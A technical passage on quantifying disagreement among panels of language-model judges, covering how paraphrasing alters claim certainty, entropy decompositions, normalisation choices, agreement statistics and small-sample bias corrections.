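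Claim B is also ambiguous about how many valves fail. It could mean all valves of this model or most of them. Linguists call such an unquantified statement a generic. In *Generics in science communication* (2026), language models rated generic scientific conclusions higher than experts or laypeople did, so they may overrate such statements.

We found no direct test of whether a model treats two review findings with different scope as equivalent. Li and colleagues note that no existing benchmark of naturally written answers labels these differences. A team can use their two edits to build a small test by taking real claims from its own reviews, deleting one condition or hedge from each, and counting how often the equivalence test still merges the two versions.

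### Qualifiers lost before the comparison

Even a perfect equivalence test would fail if qualifiers were lost before the test ran. In most pipelines, a language model first extracts each claim and rewrites it to stand alone, and language models often change the scope and strength of research findings when they restate them.

*Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original abstracts and articles. It counted a summary's conclusion as broader than the original if it replaced a quantified claim with a generic one, moved from past to present tense, or turned a description into a recommendation. ChatGPT-4o, DeepSeek and LLaMA 3.3 70B overgeneralised in 26% to 73% of cases, depending on the model and prompt. The Claude models' summaries did not differ significantly from the original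 texts in this respect.

One trial found that a diabetes drug, at either of two weekly doses, improved blood sugar control more than a placebo over 26 weeks. LLaMA's summary called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" and left out the doses and the period. ChatGPT-4o turned an association into a cause by changing a factor that "was associated with" a lower risk of diabetes into one that "lowers the risk". These rates probably overstate the error rate in claim extraction, because summaries are likely to lose more than single-sentence rewrites, and a change of tense alone matters little in many reviews.

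Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, studied single sentences and newer models. They asked five models to paraphrase scientific findings and sentences from radiology reports, then had GPT-5.4 mini judge whether the original or the paraphrase sounded more certain. Certainty changed in 37.5% to 64% of the scientific paraphrases and 24% to 38% of the radiology ones. Across all their sentence-level tasks, most of the models made claims more certain at least 1.5 times as often as they made them less certain.

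Using a larger model did not reliably help. Claude Opus 4.7 changed the certainty of 27.4% of the radiology sentences, compared with 29.1% for the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Repeated rewriting increased the errors in radiology. Haiku had made 20% of sentences more certain after one paraphrase and 40% after five. A pipeline rewrites a claim three times if it extracts the claim, adds context and then standardises the wording.

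These changes can create disagreement that no judge expressed. Suppose a judge writes "the valve can fail" in all ten outputs, and the extraction step drops "can" from four of them. A strict test then gives this judge an entropy of 0.97 bits when the correct value is 0.

Instructions can reduce these errors but don't eliminate them. When Belem and colleagues told models to preserve meaning, add nothing unsupported and keep the same certainty, the share of scientific paraphrases with altered certainty fell from 50.6% to 40.1%. But Peters and Chin-Yee found that asking models to avoid inaccuracies roughly doubled the odds of an overgeneralised conclusion. The evidence on temperature also conflicts. Peters and Chin-Yee found that the odds of overgeneralising were 76% lower at a temperature of 0 than at 0.7, while Belem and colleagues found more changes in certainty at 0 than with ordinary sampling.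 The two studies used different models and measured different things, so a team should test both settings on its own claims.

Human labels are a weak standard for the strength of a claim. Belem and colleagues had 129 people compare the certainty expressed in 240 pairs of texts, and their agreement was 0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. GPT-5.4 mini matched the average opinion better than a typical individual did. When two texts differ only slightly in hedging, there may be no correct answer about which is stronger, which is a reason to sort strength into a few broad levels.

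### Comparing claims field by field

Instead of asking whether two whole claims mean the same, software can split each claim into fields such as subject, condition, range, population, strength and type, and compare them separately. For the four valve claims, the main fields would be:

| Claim | Fault | Temperature range | Valves covered | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Valve fails | Not stated | This model | Fails |
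| B | Valve fails | Above 80 °C | This model | Fails |
| C | Valve fails | Above 80 °C | Tested valves | Fails |
| D | Valve fails | Above 80 °C | This model | Can fail |

The entropy is 0 bits for the fault and 0.81 bits for each of the other three fields. An engineer can see from these values that the judges agree about what goes wrong but differ about when, in which valves and how reliably. The 2 bits from the strict test don't show this. The field entropies should not be added together, because their sum, 2.43 bits, is more than the entropy of the whole claims.

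"Not stated" needs to be a separate value, since a missing range could mean "at any temperature" or be an oversight. The direction of entailment also depends on the field. A narrow range for a measured value entails a wider one, but a claim that holds over a wide range of conditions entails the same claim over a narrower range. For example, "fails above 70 °C" entails "fails above 80 °C".

The model that fills in the fields can drop a hedge, as a summariser can. Copying the judge's exact words into the strength field reduces this risk. A simple rule can then sort words such as "may", "can" and "always" into levels of strength.

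### Recording which claim is narrower

A second repair keeps one-way entailment as a "narrower than" relation, much as Kunitomo-Jacquin and colleagues do between classes. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) uses a similar structure to check answers against requirements and evidence. An NLI model supplies the links in its graph, which separates "specificity" links from "support", "conflict" and "coverage" links.

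The evaluator can then calculate the entropy twice, first keeping narrower claims separate and then merging them with the broader ones. For the valve, the results are 2 bits and 0 bits, which shows that the judges differ only in how broadly they state the same finding. This works when the claims form a single chain, with each claim entailing the next broader one. If one judge writes that the valve fails only above 80 °C and another that it fails only below freezing, both claims entail "the valve can fail", and merging them through that vague claim would hide the conflict.

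A graded score is simpler but gives less information. *PEDANTIC* (2025), a dataset of patent claims, includes a prompt for a language model to score how closely two objections match, where 5 means essentially identical reasons and 4 means closely related ones. A score of 4 would not show which objection is broader.

### Asking for the missing condition

When the text doesn't make the scope clear, the evaluator can ask every judge a neutral follow-up question, such as "At what temperatures does the valve fail, and which valves does the evidence cover?" If the judge that wrote "the valve fails" replies "above 80 °C", the apparent difference from claim B was only an omission. If it replies "at any temperature", the evaluator can ask the second judge what happens at 60 °C.

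The reply may be a new judgement rather than a clarification, because temperature might have played no part in the original review. The evaluator should therefore keep the original claim alongside the reply. To limit extra outputs, the evaluator can ask for clarification only where the strict and loose tests give different classes.

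## Computing entropy across judges and separating its two sources

Once the software has grouped all the outputs on an issue, every judge has a distribution over the same meaning classes. The pooled entropy is the entropy of the average of these distributions. It splits exactly into variation within judges and disagreement between them.

### From counts to pooled entropy

Suppose K judges produce outputs that fall into J classes. Let p_k(j) be the share of judge k's outputs in class j. If three of a judge's four outputs are in class X and one is in class Y, then p_k(X) = 0.75 and p_k(Y) = 0.25, and the judge's semantic entropy, H(p_k), is 0.81 bits.

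The pooled distribution is the weighted average

p̄(j) = Σ_k w_k p_k(j)

where the weights w_k add up to 1. With equal weights, each is 1/K. The pooled entropy is

H(p̄) = −Σ_j p̄(j) log₂ p̄(j)

If every judge supplies the same number of outputs, weighting the judges equally gives the same distribution as pooling all their outputs. The two can differ when the evaluator leaves out outputs that don't address an issue. Suppose judge A addresses it in eight outputs and always chooses X, while judge B addresses it in two and chooses X once and Y once. Pooling the ten outputs gives judge A four times the weight of judge B, and the pooled entropy is 0.47 bits. The plain average of the two judges' entropies is 0.5 bits, so subtracting it from the pooled entropy would give an impossible disagreement of −0.03 bits. Averaging the entropies with the same four-to-one weights gives 0.2 bits, and the disagreement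 is 0.27 bits. With equal weights in both steps, the disagreement is 0.31 bits. Either weighting is valid if both steps use it, but equal weights prevent a judge that mentions the issue more often from dominating the result.

### Splitting the pooled entropy

The derivation takes three steps:

1. Replace the first p̄(j) in the entropy formula with its definition: H(p̄) = −Σ_k w_k Σ_j p_k(j) log₂ p̄(j).
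2. Write log₂ p̄(j) as log₂ p_k(j) − log₂ [p_k(j) / p̄(j)]. The formula becomes −Σ_k w_k Σ_j p_k(j) log₂ p_k(j) + Σ_k w_k Σ_j p_k(j) log₂ [p_k(j) / p̄(j)].
3. The first part is the weighted mean of the judges' entropies. In the second part, the sum over j is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence of judge k from the pool, so H(p̄) = Σ_k w_k H(p_k) + Σ_k w_k KL(p_k ‖ p̄).

The KL divergence measures how far a judge's distribution is from the pooled one. It is zero when the two are identical and positive otherwise. The formula never divides by zero, because any class a judge uses has a positive share in the pool.

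The first part is the within-judge uncertainty, and the second is the between-judge disagreement, also called the generalised Jensen-Shannon divergence. The disagreement equals the average number of bits one learns about an output's class from knowing which judge wrote it. It is zero when all the judges have the same distribution over classes.

With K equally weighted judges and J classes, disagreement cannot exceed log₂ min(K, J) bits. The pooled share p̄(j) is at least w_k p_k(j), so the ratio p_k(j) / p̄(j) is at most 1/w_k, which here equals K. No judge's KL divergence can therefore exceed log₂ K. Disagreement is also part of the pooled entropy, which cannot exceed log₂ J. For example, four judges can disagree by up to 2 bits if there are at least four classes, but by at most 1 bit if there are only two.

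### Four small panels

In each panel below, four judges produce four outputs each. Every output is in class X ("the supply pressure is too high") or class Y ("the supply pressure is correct"). Four outputs per judge are too few for a reliable estimate, but they keep the arithmetic short.

| Panel | What the judges write | Pooled entropy | Within-judge uncertainty | Between-judge disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
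| 1 | Every judge writes X twice and Y twice | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| 2 | Two judges always write X, two always write Y | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| 3 | Two judges write X three times and Y once, two do the reverse | 1 bit | 0.81 bits | 0.19 bits |
| 4 | Three judges always write X, one always writes Y | 0.81 bits | 0 bits | 0.81 bits |

The first two panels have the same pooled distribution, with half the outputs in each class. In panel 1, each judge's distribution matches the pool, so each judge has an entropy of 1 bit and a KL divergence of 0. In panel 2, each judge always gives outputs in one class, so its entropy is 0. A judge that always writes X has p_k(X) = 1 while the pool has 0.5, so its KL divergence is log₂(1 / 0.5) = 1 bit. The same holds for the judges that always write Y.

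Panel 3 would look the same as panel 2 if each judge cast one vote for its most frequent class. Panel 3's disagreement is much smaller than panel 2's because some of every judge's outputs fall in each class. In panel 4, the judges' individual KL divergences show which judge differs from the rest. The dissenter's divergence is 2 bits, and each of the others' is 0.42 bits.

### Three published versions

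Till, Smeaton and colleagues (2025), in *Teaming LLMs to Detect and Mitigate Hallucinations*, use the pooled entropy on its own and call it consortium entropy. They wanted to catch wrong answers that one model gives consistently, on the theory that models with different training are less likely to repeat the same mistake. They usually divided 40 responses equally among the models, or 39 when there were three. They grouped the responses by rule, putting together those that chose the same multiple-choice option or gave mathematically equal answers. Consortium entropy doesn't separate the two kinds of spread, so panels 1 and 2 would get the same score. That may be enough for deciding whether to trust an answer, since either kind of spread is a warning, but not for deciding what to do next.

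Sun, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *CoE*, proposed Collaborative Entropy in March 2026. It adds the two parts together:

CoE = (1/K) Σ_k H(p_k) + Σ_k w_k KL(p_k ‖ p̄)

With equal weights, this is exactly the pooled entropy, so Collaborative Entropy and consortium entropy would be equal for the same class distributions. Collaborative Entropy would then add only the separate reporting of the parts. However, Sun and colleagues calculate class probabilities from token probabilities, whereas Till and colleagues count responses.

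The identity fails when the weights are unequal, because the first part of the formula stays unweighted. Suppose judge A always writes X, judge B always writes Y, and judge C writes X half the time and Y half the time. The table shows the result for three sets of weights.

| Weights of A, B and C | Pooled entropy | Weighted mean entropy | Unweighted mean entropy | Weighted mean KL divergence | Collaborative Entropy |
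|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ | 1 bit | 0.33 bits | 0.33 bits | 0.67 bits | 1 bit |
| 0.45, 0.45, 0.1 | 1 bit | 0.1 bits | 0.33 bits | 0.9 bits | 1.23 bits |
| 0.1, 0.1, 0.8 | 1 bit | 0.8 bits | 0.33 bits | 0.2 bits | 0.53 bits |

The second result is above 1 bit, the highest entropy that two classes can have. This matters in practice because Sun and colleagues also propose a procedure that adjusts the models' weights. Using w_k in both parts of the formula would fix the problem.

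Sun and colleagues also present the KL divergence as an alternative to the Jensen-Shannon divergence, and argue that its asymmetry makes it more sensitive. But the weighted mean of the judges' KL divergences from the pool is the generalised Jensen-Shannon divergence of the whole panel. They appear to be comparing it with the two-way Jensen-Shannon divergence between each model and the pool. For panel 2, the two-way version would give 0.31 bits instead of 1, and adding it to the within-judge uncertainty would not give the pooled entropy.

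*CUSP* (Yu, Garcia and colleagues, September 2026) presents the clearest version, designed for models that answer questions about images. Each model gives ten responses. Software groups the responses into shared classes, using a language model when the answers are free-form. The method needs only the responses. The paper states the identity and the upper limit explicitly, and it reports the pooled entropy and the disagreement as separate scores, each rescaled to between 0 and 1.

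Yu and colleagues give every model equal weight. Giving more weight to models with low entropy would assume that consistency is a sign of accuracy and that entropies are comparable between models, so a consistently wrong model could gain influence. This is also a good reason to weight judges equally in a panel. Yu and colleagues give another reason, which is that equal weights let the total entropy split exactly into its two parts, but any fixed weights do this if they apply to both parts. Unequal weights may make sense when two judges are versions of the same model and the evaluator wants them to count as one.

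### Why "aleatoric" and "epistemic" are poor labels

Sun and colleagues call the within-judge part aleatoric and the between-judge part epistemic. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from ambiguity or randomness that more knowledge would not remove, and epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge. If these labels were right, an evaluator could use the two numbers to decide whether to clarify the task or find better-informed judges.

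The labels come from a version of the identity for a single model with uncertain parameters, where the second part measures how much the predictions depend on which parameters training happened to produce. Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026) point out in *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* that this requires a probability distribution over the parameters, which can't be approximated for large language models because the parameters are too numerous and often inaccessible. A panel of judges from several companies is not a random sample from any such distribution, and any ignorance the judges share would not show up as disagreement.

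Other researchers apply the same identity to a single model and vary the question:

- *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) uses several paraphrases of each question. It treats variation between paraphrases as epistemic, because a model that knows the answer should not be sensitive to the wording.
- Walha, Gruber and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Decomposition in Large Language Models*, generate several interpretations of an ambiguous question. "Who's won the most World Series in baseball?" could be about teams or players, so they treat variation between interpretations as aleatoric. Any variation that remains within one interpretation is epistemic.
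- Azizi (2026), in *Matchability-Aware Conformal Prediction for Open-Ended Language Model Generation*, labels the parts as Walha and colleagues do.

| Work | What varies | Within-part label | Between-part label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | Model | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
| *Mapping from Meaning* | Paraphrase | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
| Walha and colleagues | Interpretation | Epistemic | Aleatoric |
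| Azizi | Interpretation or paraphrase | Epistemic | Aleatoric |

For factual questions, Azizi's "clarifications" only rephrase the question. Azizi and *Mapping from Meaning* therefore use nearly the same procedure but give its results opposite labels. The labels depend on what the researchers assume about the source of the variation, and the entropy calculation cannot show whether that assumption is correct.

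The within-judge part can easily reflect a lack of knowledge. A judge that lacks the stability limit of a numerical scheme might guess, calling the time step too large in half its outputs and acceptable in the other half. Its entropy is 1 bit, which would be aleatoric under Sun and colleagues' labels, but giving it the limit could reduce the entropy to 0. Sun and colleagues acknowledge this problem in their limitations.

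Park and Cho, in *Efficient semantic uncertainty quantification in language models via diversity-steered sampling*, also call semantic entropy aleatoric, but their example shows why it can be either aleatoric or epistemic. They consider the request "Name one way to measure the Hubble constant", the rate at which the universe expands. A knowledgeable model might name a different valid method each time. A model that lacks the knowledge might invent methods, such as tracking the colour of moonlight reflected off asteroids. In both cases the answers fall into several classes, and the entropy can be the same.

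*Semantic Energy* (2025) goes further and claims that semantic entropy reflects only aleatoric uncertainty. Its evidence is a model that gave the same wrong answer five times and so had an entropy of zero. This shows that entropy can miss a lack of knowledge, but not that it always does. In the drug example from Farquhar and colleagues, missing knowledge did raise the entropy, because the model's answers varied between a correct target and a wrong one.

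The between-judge part can also mix different causes. Suppose the instructions give a supply pressure of 2 bar without saying whether it is gauge or absolute. Two judges always read it as gauge and report that the pressure is too high, while two always read it as absolute and report that it is correct. The result matches panel 2, with 1 bit of disagreement, but the cause is an ambiguous instruction. Sun and colleagues mention that differences in verbosity or formatting between models could also register as disagreement.

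The names "within-judge" and "between-judge" describe what the numbers measure without implying a cause. To find the cause, an evaluator can change one thing and sample again. If both parts fall when the judges receive the missing stability limit, the cause was a lack of knowledge. Disagreement that disappears when the instructions specify gauge pressure came from ambiguity in the instructions.

### Putting the results on a scale from 0 to 1

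A value in bits is hard to interpret without knowing its maximum, so many researchers divide it by a maximum. Yu and colleagues divide the pooled entropy by log₂ J, where J is the number of classes found. Disagreement among K judges has a maximum of log₂ K when there are at least as many classes as judges, so log₂ K is another natural choice. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026) and *HalluScan* (2026) divide a single model's entropy by the logarithm of the number of outputs, which is the maximum when every output has its own class.

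The table shows each denominator applied to panels where half the judges always write X and half always write Y, with four outputs per judge. The pooled entropy and the disagreement are both 1 bit in every panel.

| Judges | Divided by log₂ J | Divided by log₂ K | Divided by log₂ of the number of outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.19 |

Dividing by log₂ K gives an even split a lower score in a larger panel, although the judges are just as divided. Dividing by the logarithm of the number of outputs has the same effect, and also lowers the score when the evaluator samples more outputs from the same judges. Log₂ K is also unsuitable for the pooled entropy because the resulting score can exceed 1. For example, two judges that each spread their outputs evenly over the same four classes have a pooled entropy of 2 bits and would score 2.

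Dividing by log₂ J gives even two-way and four-way splits the same score of 1, which hides the difference between them. The normalised score can also fall when disagreement rises. Suppose a judge in panel 2 that always wrote Y changes one of its four outputs to a new class, Z. The pooled entropy rises from 1 to 1.27 bits, but there are now three classes, so the normalised score falls from 1 to 0.80. A single false split could have the same effect on the score.

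For disagreement, Yu and colleagues divide by log₂ min(K, J), the upper limit derived above. This avoids penalising large panels when there are only two classes, but the result still depends on the number of classes found. In the example with class Z, disagreement rises from 1 to 1.07 bits while the normalised score falls from 1 to 0.67. Sometimes a panel also cannot reach the limit. For example, three judges cannot divide evenly between two classes, so their maximum score is 0.92.

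If the total and its parts are divided by different denominators, the parts may also no longer add up to the total. Suppose one judge writes A nine times and B once, and another writes C nine times and D once. The pooled entropy is 1.47 bits, or 0.73 after dividing by log₂ 4. The disagreement is 1 bit, or 1 after dividing by log₂ 2, so its score is higher than the score for the total that contains it.

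Another option is the share of the pooled entropy that comes from disagreement, which is 0% in panel 1, 19% in panel 3 and 100% in panel 2. *Mapping from Meaning* uses a ratio like this to measure a model's sensitivity to wording. The ratio is a good guide to where the spread comes from, but not to how large it is, because one consistent dissenter among 20 consistent judges also gives 100%.

An evaluator ranking issues reviewed by the same panel can leave the entropy values in bits. Dividing them all by the same number would not change the order, but dividing by a number that varies with J could. To compare panels, the evaluator also needs the number of judges, classes and outputs.

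### The probability that two judges' outputs differ

A simpler measure is the probability that outputs from two different judges fall in different classes. For judges a and b it is

1 − Σ_j p_a(j) p_b(j)

and the average over all pairs of judges describes the panel. It is easier to explain to an engineer than a number of bits, but it mixes the two sources of variation unless the evaluator also reports how often two outputs from the same judge differ. The table treats each judge's shares as probabilities.

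| Panel | Outputs from different judges differ | Outputs from the same judge differ | Between-judge disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: every judge split evenly | 50% | 50% | 0 bits |
| 2: two judges against two | 67% | 0% | 1 bit |
| 3: judges lean three to one | 54% | 38% | 0.19 bits |
| 4: one dissenter | 50% | 0% | 0.81 bits |

Panels 1 and 4 have the same value in the first column for opposite reasons. The difference between the first two columns distinguishes the two panels, and it is zero only when all the judges have the same distribution.

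Walha and colleagues prove that any concave measure of spread splits exactly into its average within groups and a non-negative remainder between them. A measure is concave if its value for a mixture of distributions is never below the average of their separate values. Shannon entropy is concave, and so is 1 − Σ_j p(j)², the probability that two random outputs differ. For panel 2, the second measure gives a total of 0.5, all of it between judges. It is less sensitive than entropy to rare classes, which is a drawback when the rare class contains a serious fault that only one judge found.

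### Krippendorff's alpha

Researchers who label texts by hand often check their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

D_o is the observed share of label pairs on the same issue that differ, and D_e is the share expected if the labels were shuffled at random across all issues. Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. It can be computed when labels are missing, so a judge does not have to address every issue.

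Suppose four judges each label ten issues as "fault" or "no fault". They all choose "fault" on nine issues and split two against two on the tenth. Two-thirds of the label pairs on that issue differ, so D_o is 0.067. Because 38 of the 40 labels are "fault", D_e is only 0.097, and alpha is 0.32. Now suppose they agree on "fault" for five issues and "no fault" for four, and again split evenly on one. D_o is the same, but D_e is 0.508 and alpha is 0.87. Alpha is lower in the first case because judges who nearly always write "fault" would mostly agree by chance.

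This correction is useful for assessing the reliability of a whole panel, since some judges report a fault in almost everything. But alpha can't rank issues. When it is calculated for a single issue, D_o and D_e are equal, so alpha is 0 whenever the judges differ at all.

Alpha also requires labels that mean the same thing on every issue. Meaning classes don't, because "class 1" might be a pressure on one issue and a boundary condition on the next. Alpha would suit the fixed list of failure types in the study by Hamdi and colleagues, or a decision such as "accept" or "reject". Using one label per judge also discards the variation in that judge's outputs, so a judge whose outputs split six to four between two classes counts the same as one whose outputs all fall in one class.

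### Graded measures

Entropy doesn't measure how far apart values are once they fall in separate classes, so a disagreement between 2 bar and 2.1 bar counts the same as one between 2 bar and 200 bar.

Nikitin, Kossen and colleagues, in *Kernel Language Entropy*, designed a measure that takes account of similarity. Ordinary semantic entropy separates "apple" from "granny smith" as completely as from "house". Theirs works as follows:

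1. Make a table, called a kernel, that gives the similarity of every pair of outputs. Each output has a similarity of 1 with itself.
2. Divide every entry by the number of outputs, so that the diagonal adds up to 1.
3. Compute the table's eigenvalues. For a valid kernel, these are never negative and add up to 1, as probabilities do.
4. Put the eigenvalues into the Shannon entropy formula. The result is the von Neumann entropy, a measure from quantum physics.

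For two equally common answers with similarity s, the only eigenvalues that contribute to the entropy are (1 + s)/2 and (1 − s)/2. The entropy is 1 bit when s = 0, the same as semantic entropy, and 0 when s = 1. Nikitin and colleagues prove that, for any grouping, semantic entropy is the special case where outputs in the same class have a similarity of 1 and outputs in different classes have a similarity of 0.

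Von Neumann entropy is concave, so it also splits into a within-judge and a between-judge part. Walha and colleagues derived this split for interpretations of a question, and the same algebra applies to judges. If the two answers in each panel had a similarity of 0.9, the pooled entropy would be 0.29 bits in both panels, all of it within judges in panel 1 and between judges in panel 2.

The result depends heavily on the similarity scores. Nikitin and colleagues derive theirs from an NLI model's output with a formula whose setting controls how far similarity spreads between related answers. If the setting is too high, the entropy drops towards zero. They also note that such scores rest on a broader idea of relatedness, which can include antonyms. "The valve opens too early" and "the valve opens too late" could therefore count as similar, which would hide the contradiction.

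Averaging the distance between every pair of outputs is a simpler graded measure, but it can count differences in wording as disagreement. *Visual Semantic Entropy* (Huy, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) shows that the average distance is still above zero when all the outputs mean the same but have different embeddings. This could be particularly misleading for a panel, because each model tends to have its own style. Differences in style would make outputs from different judges further apart than outputs from the same judge, which is also what disagreement between judges would do.

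Huy and colleagues recommend grouping the outputs into meaning classes first, then measuring distances only between classes, weighted by how common each class is. Nikitin and colleagues' method has a version that works on classes in the same way. Grouping first removes the effect of wording within a class, but the evaluator must then rely on the equivalence test.

Embeddings are poor at telling numbers apart, so an evaluator can calculate the similarity of quantities directly from the parsed values. One option for positive quantities is to divide the smaller value by the larger, which gives a similarity of 0.95 for 2 and 2.1 bar and 0.01 for 2 and 200 bar. In panel 2, the von Neumann entropy would be 0.16 bits for the first pair and 1.00 for the second.

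A graded measure can also give too little weight to a small difference that matters. If a seal can withstand only 2.05 bar, classes with a boundary at that pressure would assign the full 1 bit to a disagreement between 2 and 2.1 bar, while the graded measure would place the issue near the bottom of the engineer's list.

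## Errors from few samples and wrong grouping

An entropy computed from a few outputs only estimates the value that unlimited sampling would give. The estimate can be wrong because the sample is small or because the software put outputs in the wrong classes. Drawing more outputs reduces the sampling error but does not correct recurring grouping mistakes.

### Why counts give too little entropy

Suppose an undecided judge would, over many outputs, write "the supply pressure is too high" (X) half the time and "the supply pressure is correct" (Y) half the time, so its entropy is 1 bit. A sample of four outputs splits two to two with probability 3/8, three to one with probability 1/2, and four to zero with probability 1/8. These splits give entropies of 1, 0.81 and 0 bits, for a weighted average of 0.78 bits. A sample with two classes cannot give more than 1 bit, so every error is an underestimate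 and the errors cannot cancel.

When there are more classes, a small sample can miss some of them. McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, consider classes whose frequencies are in the proportions 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. With five such classes, ten outputs miss one class on average. The entropy estimate also cannot exceed log₂ n bits for n outputs, so four outputs give at most 2 bits.

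A standard approximation for the average shortfall is (J − 1)/(2n) nats, where J is the number of classes and a nat is 1.44 bits. For the undecided judge this is 0.18 bits, slightly less than the true shortfall of 0.22 bits. Adding the approximate shortfall back to the estimate is called the Miller-Madow correction. It is difficult to apply because J should include classes that the sample missed.

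### Estimating the missing classes

McCabe and colleagues estimate the number of classes with a method from ecology, where researchers use the species they have caught to estimate how many they have not. Many species caught only once suggest that others remain unseen. The steps are:

1. Count the classes found, k, and the classes that contain only one output, f₁. The first estimate of the number of classes is kn/(n − f₁).
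2. Make a second estimate from an NLI model's entailment scores for every pair of outputs, and keep the larger of the two. If every output has its own class, the first formula divides by zero, so use the second estimate alone.
3. Multiply each class's share by k and divide by the estimated number of classes, which leaves some probability for the missing ones.
4. Compute each class's term in the entropy formula from its reduced share, then divide the term by the probability that n outputs would include such a class at least once. This gives rare classes extra weight to make up for similar ones that the sample missed.

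If a judge gives seven outputs in one class, two in another and one in a third, the entropy calculated from the raw counts is 1.16 bits. The first estimate of the number of classes is 30/9, or 3.33. If the second estimate is no larger, the shares become 0.63, 0.18 and 0.09, and the corrected entropy is 1.45 bits. The Miller-Madow correction gives 1.30 bits.

McCabe and colleagues tested the method on five models, with 3.8 to 12 billion parameters, and four sets of questions. Since the true entropy is unknown, they used semantic entropy from 100 outputs as the reference. With ten outputs, their estimator's mean squared error was 31% to 64% lower than that of plain counting across all 20 combinations of model and question set. Their estimator was also better than the other entropy estimators they tried at ranking wrong answers above right ones, but the estimated number of classes was better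 still.

The method can overestimate entropy, which matters for technical claims. On three questions, a very rare answer appeared among the first ten outputs, and the corrected entropy was still about ten times the reference value after 100 outputs. Grouping errors can also inflate the estimate. If ten outputs agree but the software wrongly puts one in a separate class, the entropy calculated from the raw counts is 0.47 bits and the correction raises it to 0.76, when the correct value is 0.

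### Bayesian estimates

A Bayesian estimator starts with a prior, an assumption about which distributions are likely, and updates it with the counts. Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian (2025), in *Hallucination Detection on a Budget*, use a Dirichlet prior, which in effect adds α imaginary outputs to each of the J possible classes. If class j has c_j real outputs and A = Jα + n, the expected entropy in nats is

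ψ(A + 1) − Σ_j [(α + c_j)/A] ψ(α + c_j + 1)

where ψ is the digamma function, a standard function available in most statistical software.

Their full method extends this formula by learning from 200 training questions how many classes to expect and by using token probabilities to set a minimum probability for each class. Across 12 combinations of models and question sets, its AUROC averages 0.75 with two outputs and 0.78 with five, compared with 0.68 and 0.76 for counting. The estimator also estimates its own variance, so the software can keep sampling on hard questions and stop early on easy ones. Ciosek and colleagues say that it needs 59% as many outputs as the original method for the same AUROC.

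Without token probabilities, an evaluator has only the formula above, whose result depends heavily on α. If there are two possible classes and all four of a judge's outputs are in class X, the estimate is 0.55 bits when α is 1 and 0.10 bits when α is 0.1. *Closely estimating the entropy of sparse graph models* (2023) describes the same problem in physics, where the prior essentially determines the entropy when data are scarce. *Does Dirichlet Prior Smoothing Solve the Shannon Entropy Estimation Problem?* (2015) concludes that it does not, because these estimators still need many more samples than classes.

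### Why disagreement comes out too high

Both the pooled entropy and the judges' own entropies are too low on average, but the judges' own entropies fall further short because each rests on fewer outputs. Subtracting their average therefore leaves too much disagreement. With K judges and n outputs each, the pooled entropy falls short by about (J − 1)/(2Kn) nats and the within-judge average by (J − 1)/(2n). If all the judges have the same distribution, the true disagreement is zero, but the measured value averages about

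(J − 1)/(2n) − (J − 1)/(2Kn) = (J − 1)(K − 1)/(2Kn) nats

*Bias-Corrected Estimators for Joint Entropy, Conditional Entropy, and Mutual Information* (Bâ, 2026) derives the same formula for mutual information, which measures disagreement when one variable is the judge and the other is the class.

The table shows four judges that are truly undecided between X and Y. The first three result columns are exact averages over all possible samples.

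| Outputs per judge | Pooled entropy | Within-judge uncertainty | Disagreement | Disagreement by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.78 bits | 0 bits | 0.78 bits | 0.54 bits |
| 4 | 0.95 bits | 0.78 bits | 0.17 bits | 0.14 bits |
| 10 | 0.98 bits | 0.92 bits | 0.06 bits | 0.05 bits |
| Unlimited | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits | 0 bits |

A single output always has an entropy of zero, so with one output per judge, all the pooled entropy counts as disagreement, whether or not the judges differ. Dividing a fixed number of outputs among more judges also increases the bias. By the formula, 16 outputs in total give a bias of 0.05 bits with two judges and 0.32 bits with eight.

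This bias can be larger than the quantity being estimated. In Bâ's motor insurance example, the true mutual information between a driver's age group and claim severity is 0.0097 nats, but the bias with 100 records is 0.03 nats.

Bâ subtracts the formula's value from the estimate and recommends this for samples of up to 200. For a panel, this correction can be wrong when judges are consistent, because the formula assumes that every judge sometimes uses every class. If two judges always write X and two always write Y, the measured disagreement of 1 bit is already correct, and subtracting 0.14 makes it too low.

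### Shuffling the judge labels

A permutation test checks whether the measured disagreement is more than chance would produce. *fastMI* (2022) uses one for mutual information because it works with small samples. For a panel, the steps are:

1. Compute the disagreement from the real data.
2. Keep every output in its class, but shuffle the labels that record which judge wrote it. Each judge keeps the same number of outputs.
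3. Compute the disagreement again, and repeat the shuffle several thousand times.
4. Find the share of shuffles with at least as much disagreement as the real data. A small share means that chance is an unlikely explanation.

The average over the shuffles also estimates the bias. *Deep generative selection models of T and B cell receptor repertoires* (2020) applies this idea to immune-system data, randomly breaking the link between two variables to measure the error from a finite sample.

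For four judges with four outputs each, one can work out every possible shuffle:

| Outputs in class X, by judge | Measured disagreement | Shuffles with at least as much |
|---|---|---|
| 4, 4, 0, 0 | 1 bit | 0.05% |
| 4, 4, 4, 0 | 0.81 bits | 0.2% |
| 3, 3, 1, 1 | 0.19 bits | 36% |

The last panel's apparent mild division is almost no evidence that its judges differ, because shuffling its labels gives 0.17 bits on average.

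A quicker method compares 2Kn times the disagreement, in nats, with a chi-square distribution that has (J − 1)(K − 1) degrees of freedom. For the last panel it gives 24% instead of 36%, so it is a poor substitute when there are few outputs.

The permutation test cannot help when each judge gives only one output, because every shuffle gives the same disagreement. An evaluator who tests 100 issues at the usual 5% threshold should expect up to five false alarms. To test whether the judges differ at all, the evaluator can add up the disagreement over all the issues and shuffle labels within each issue.

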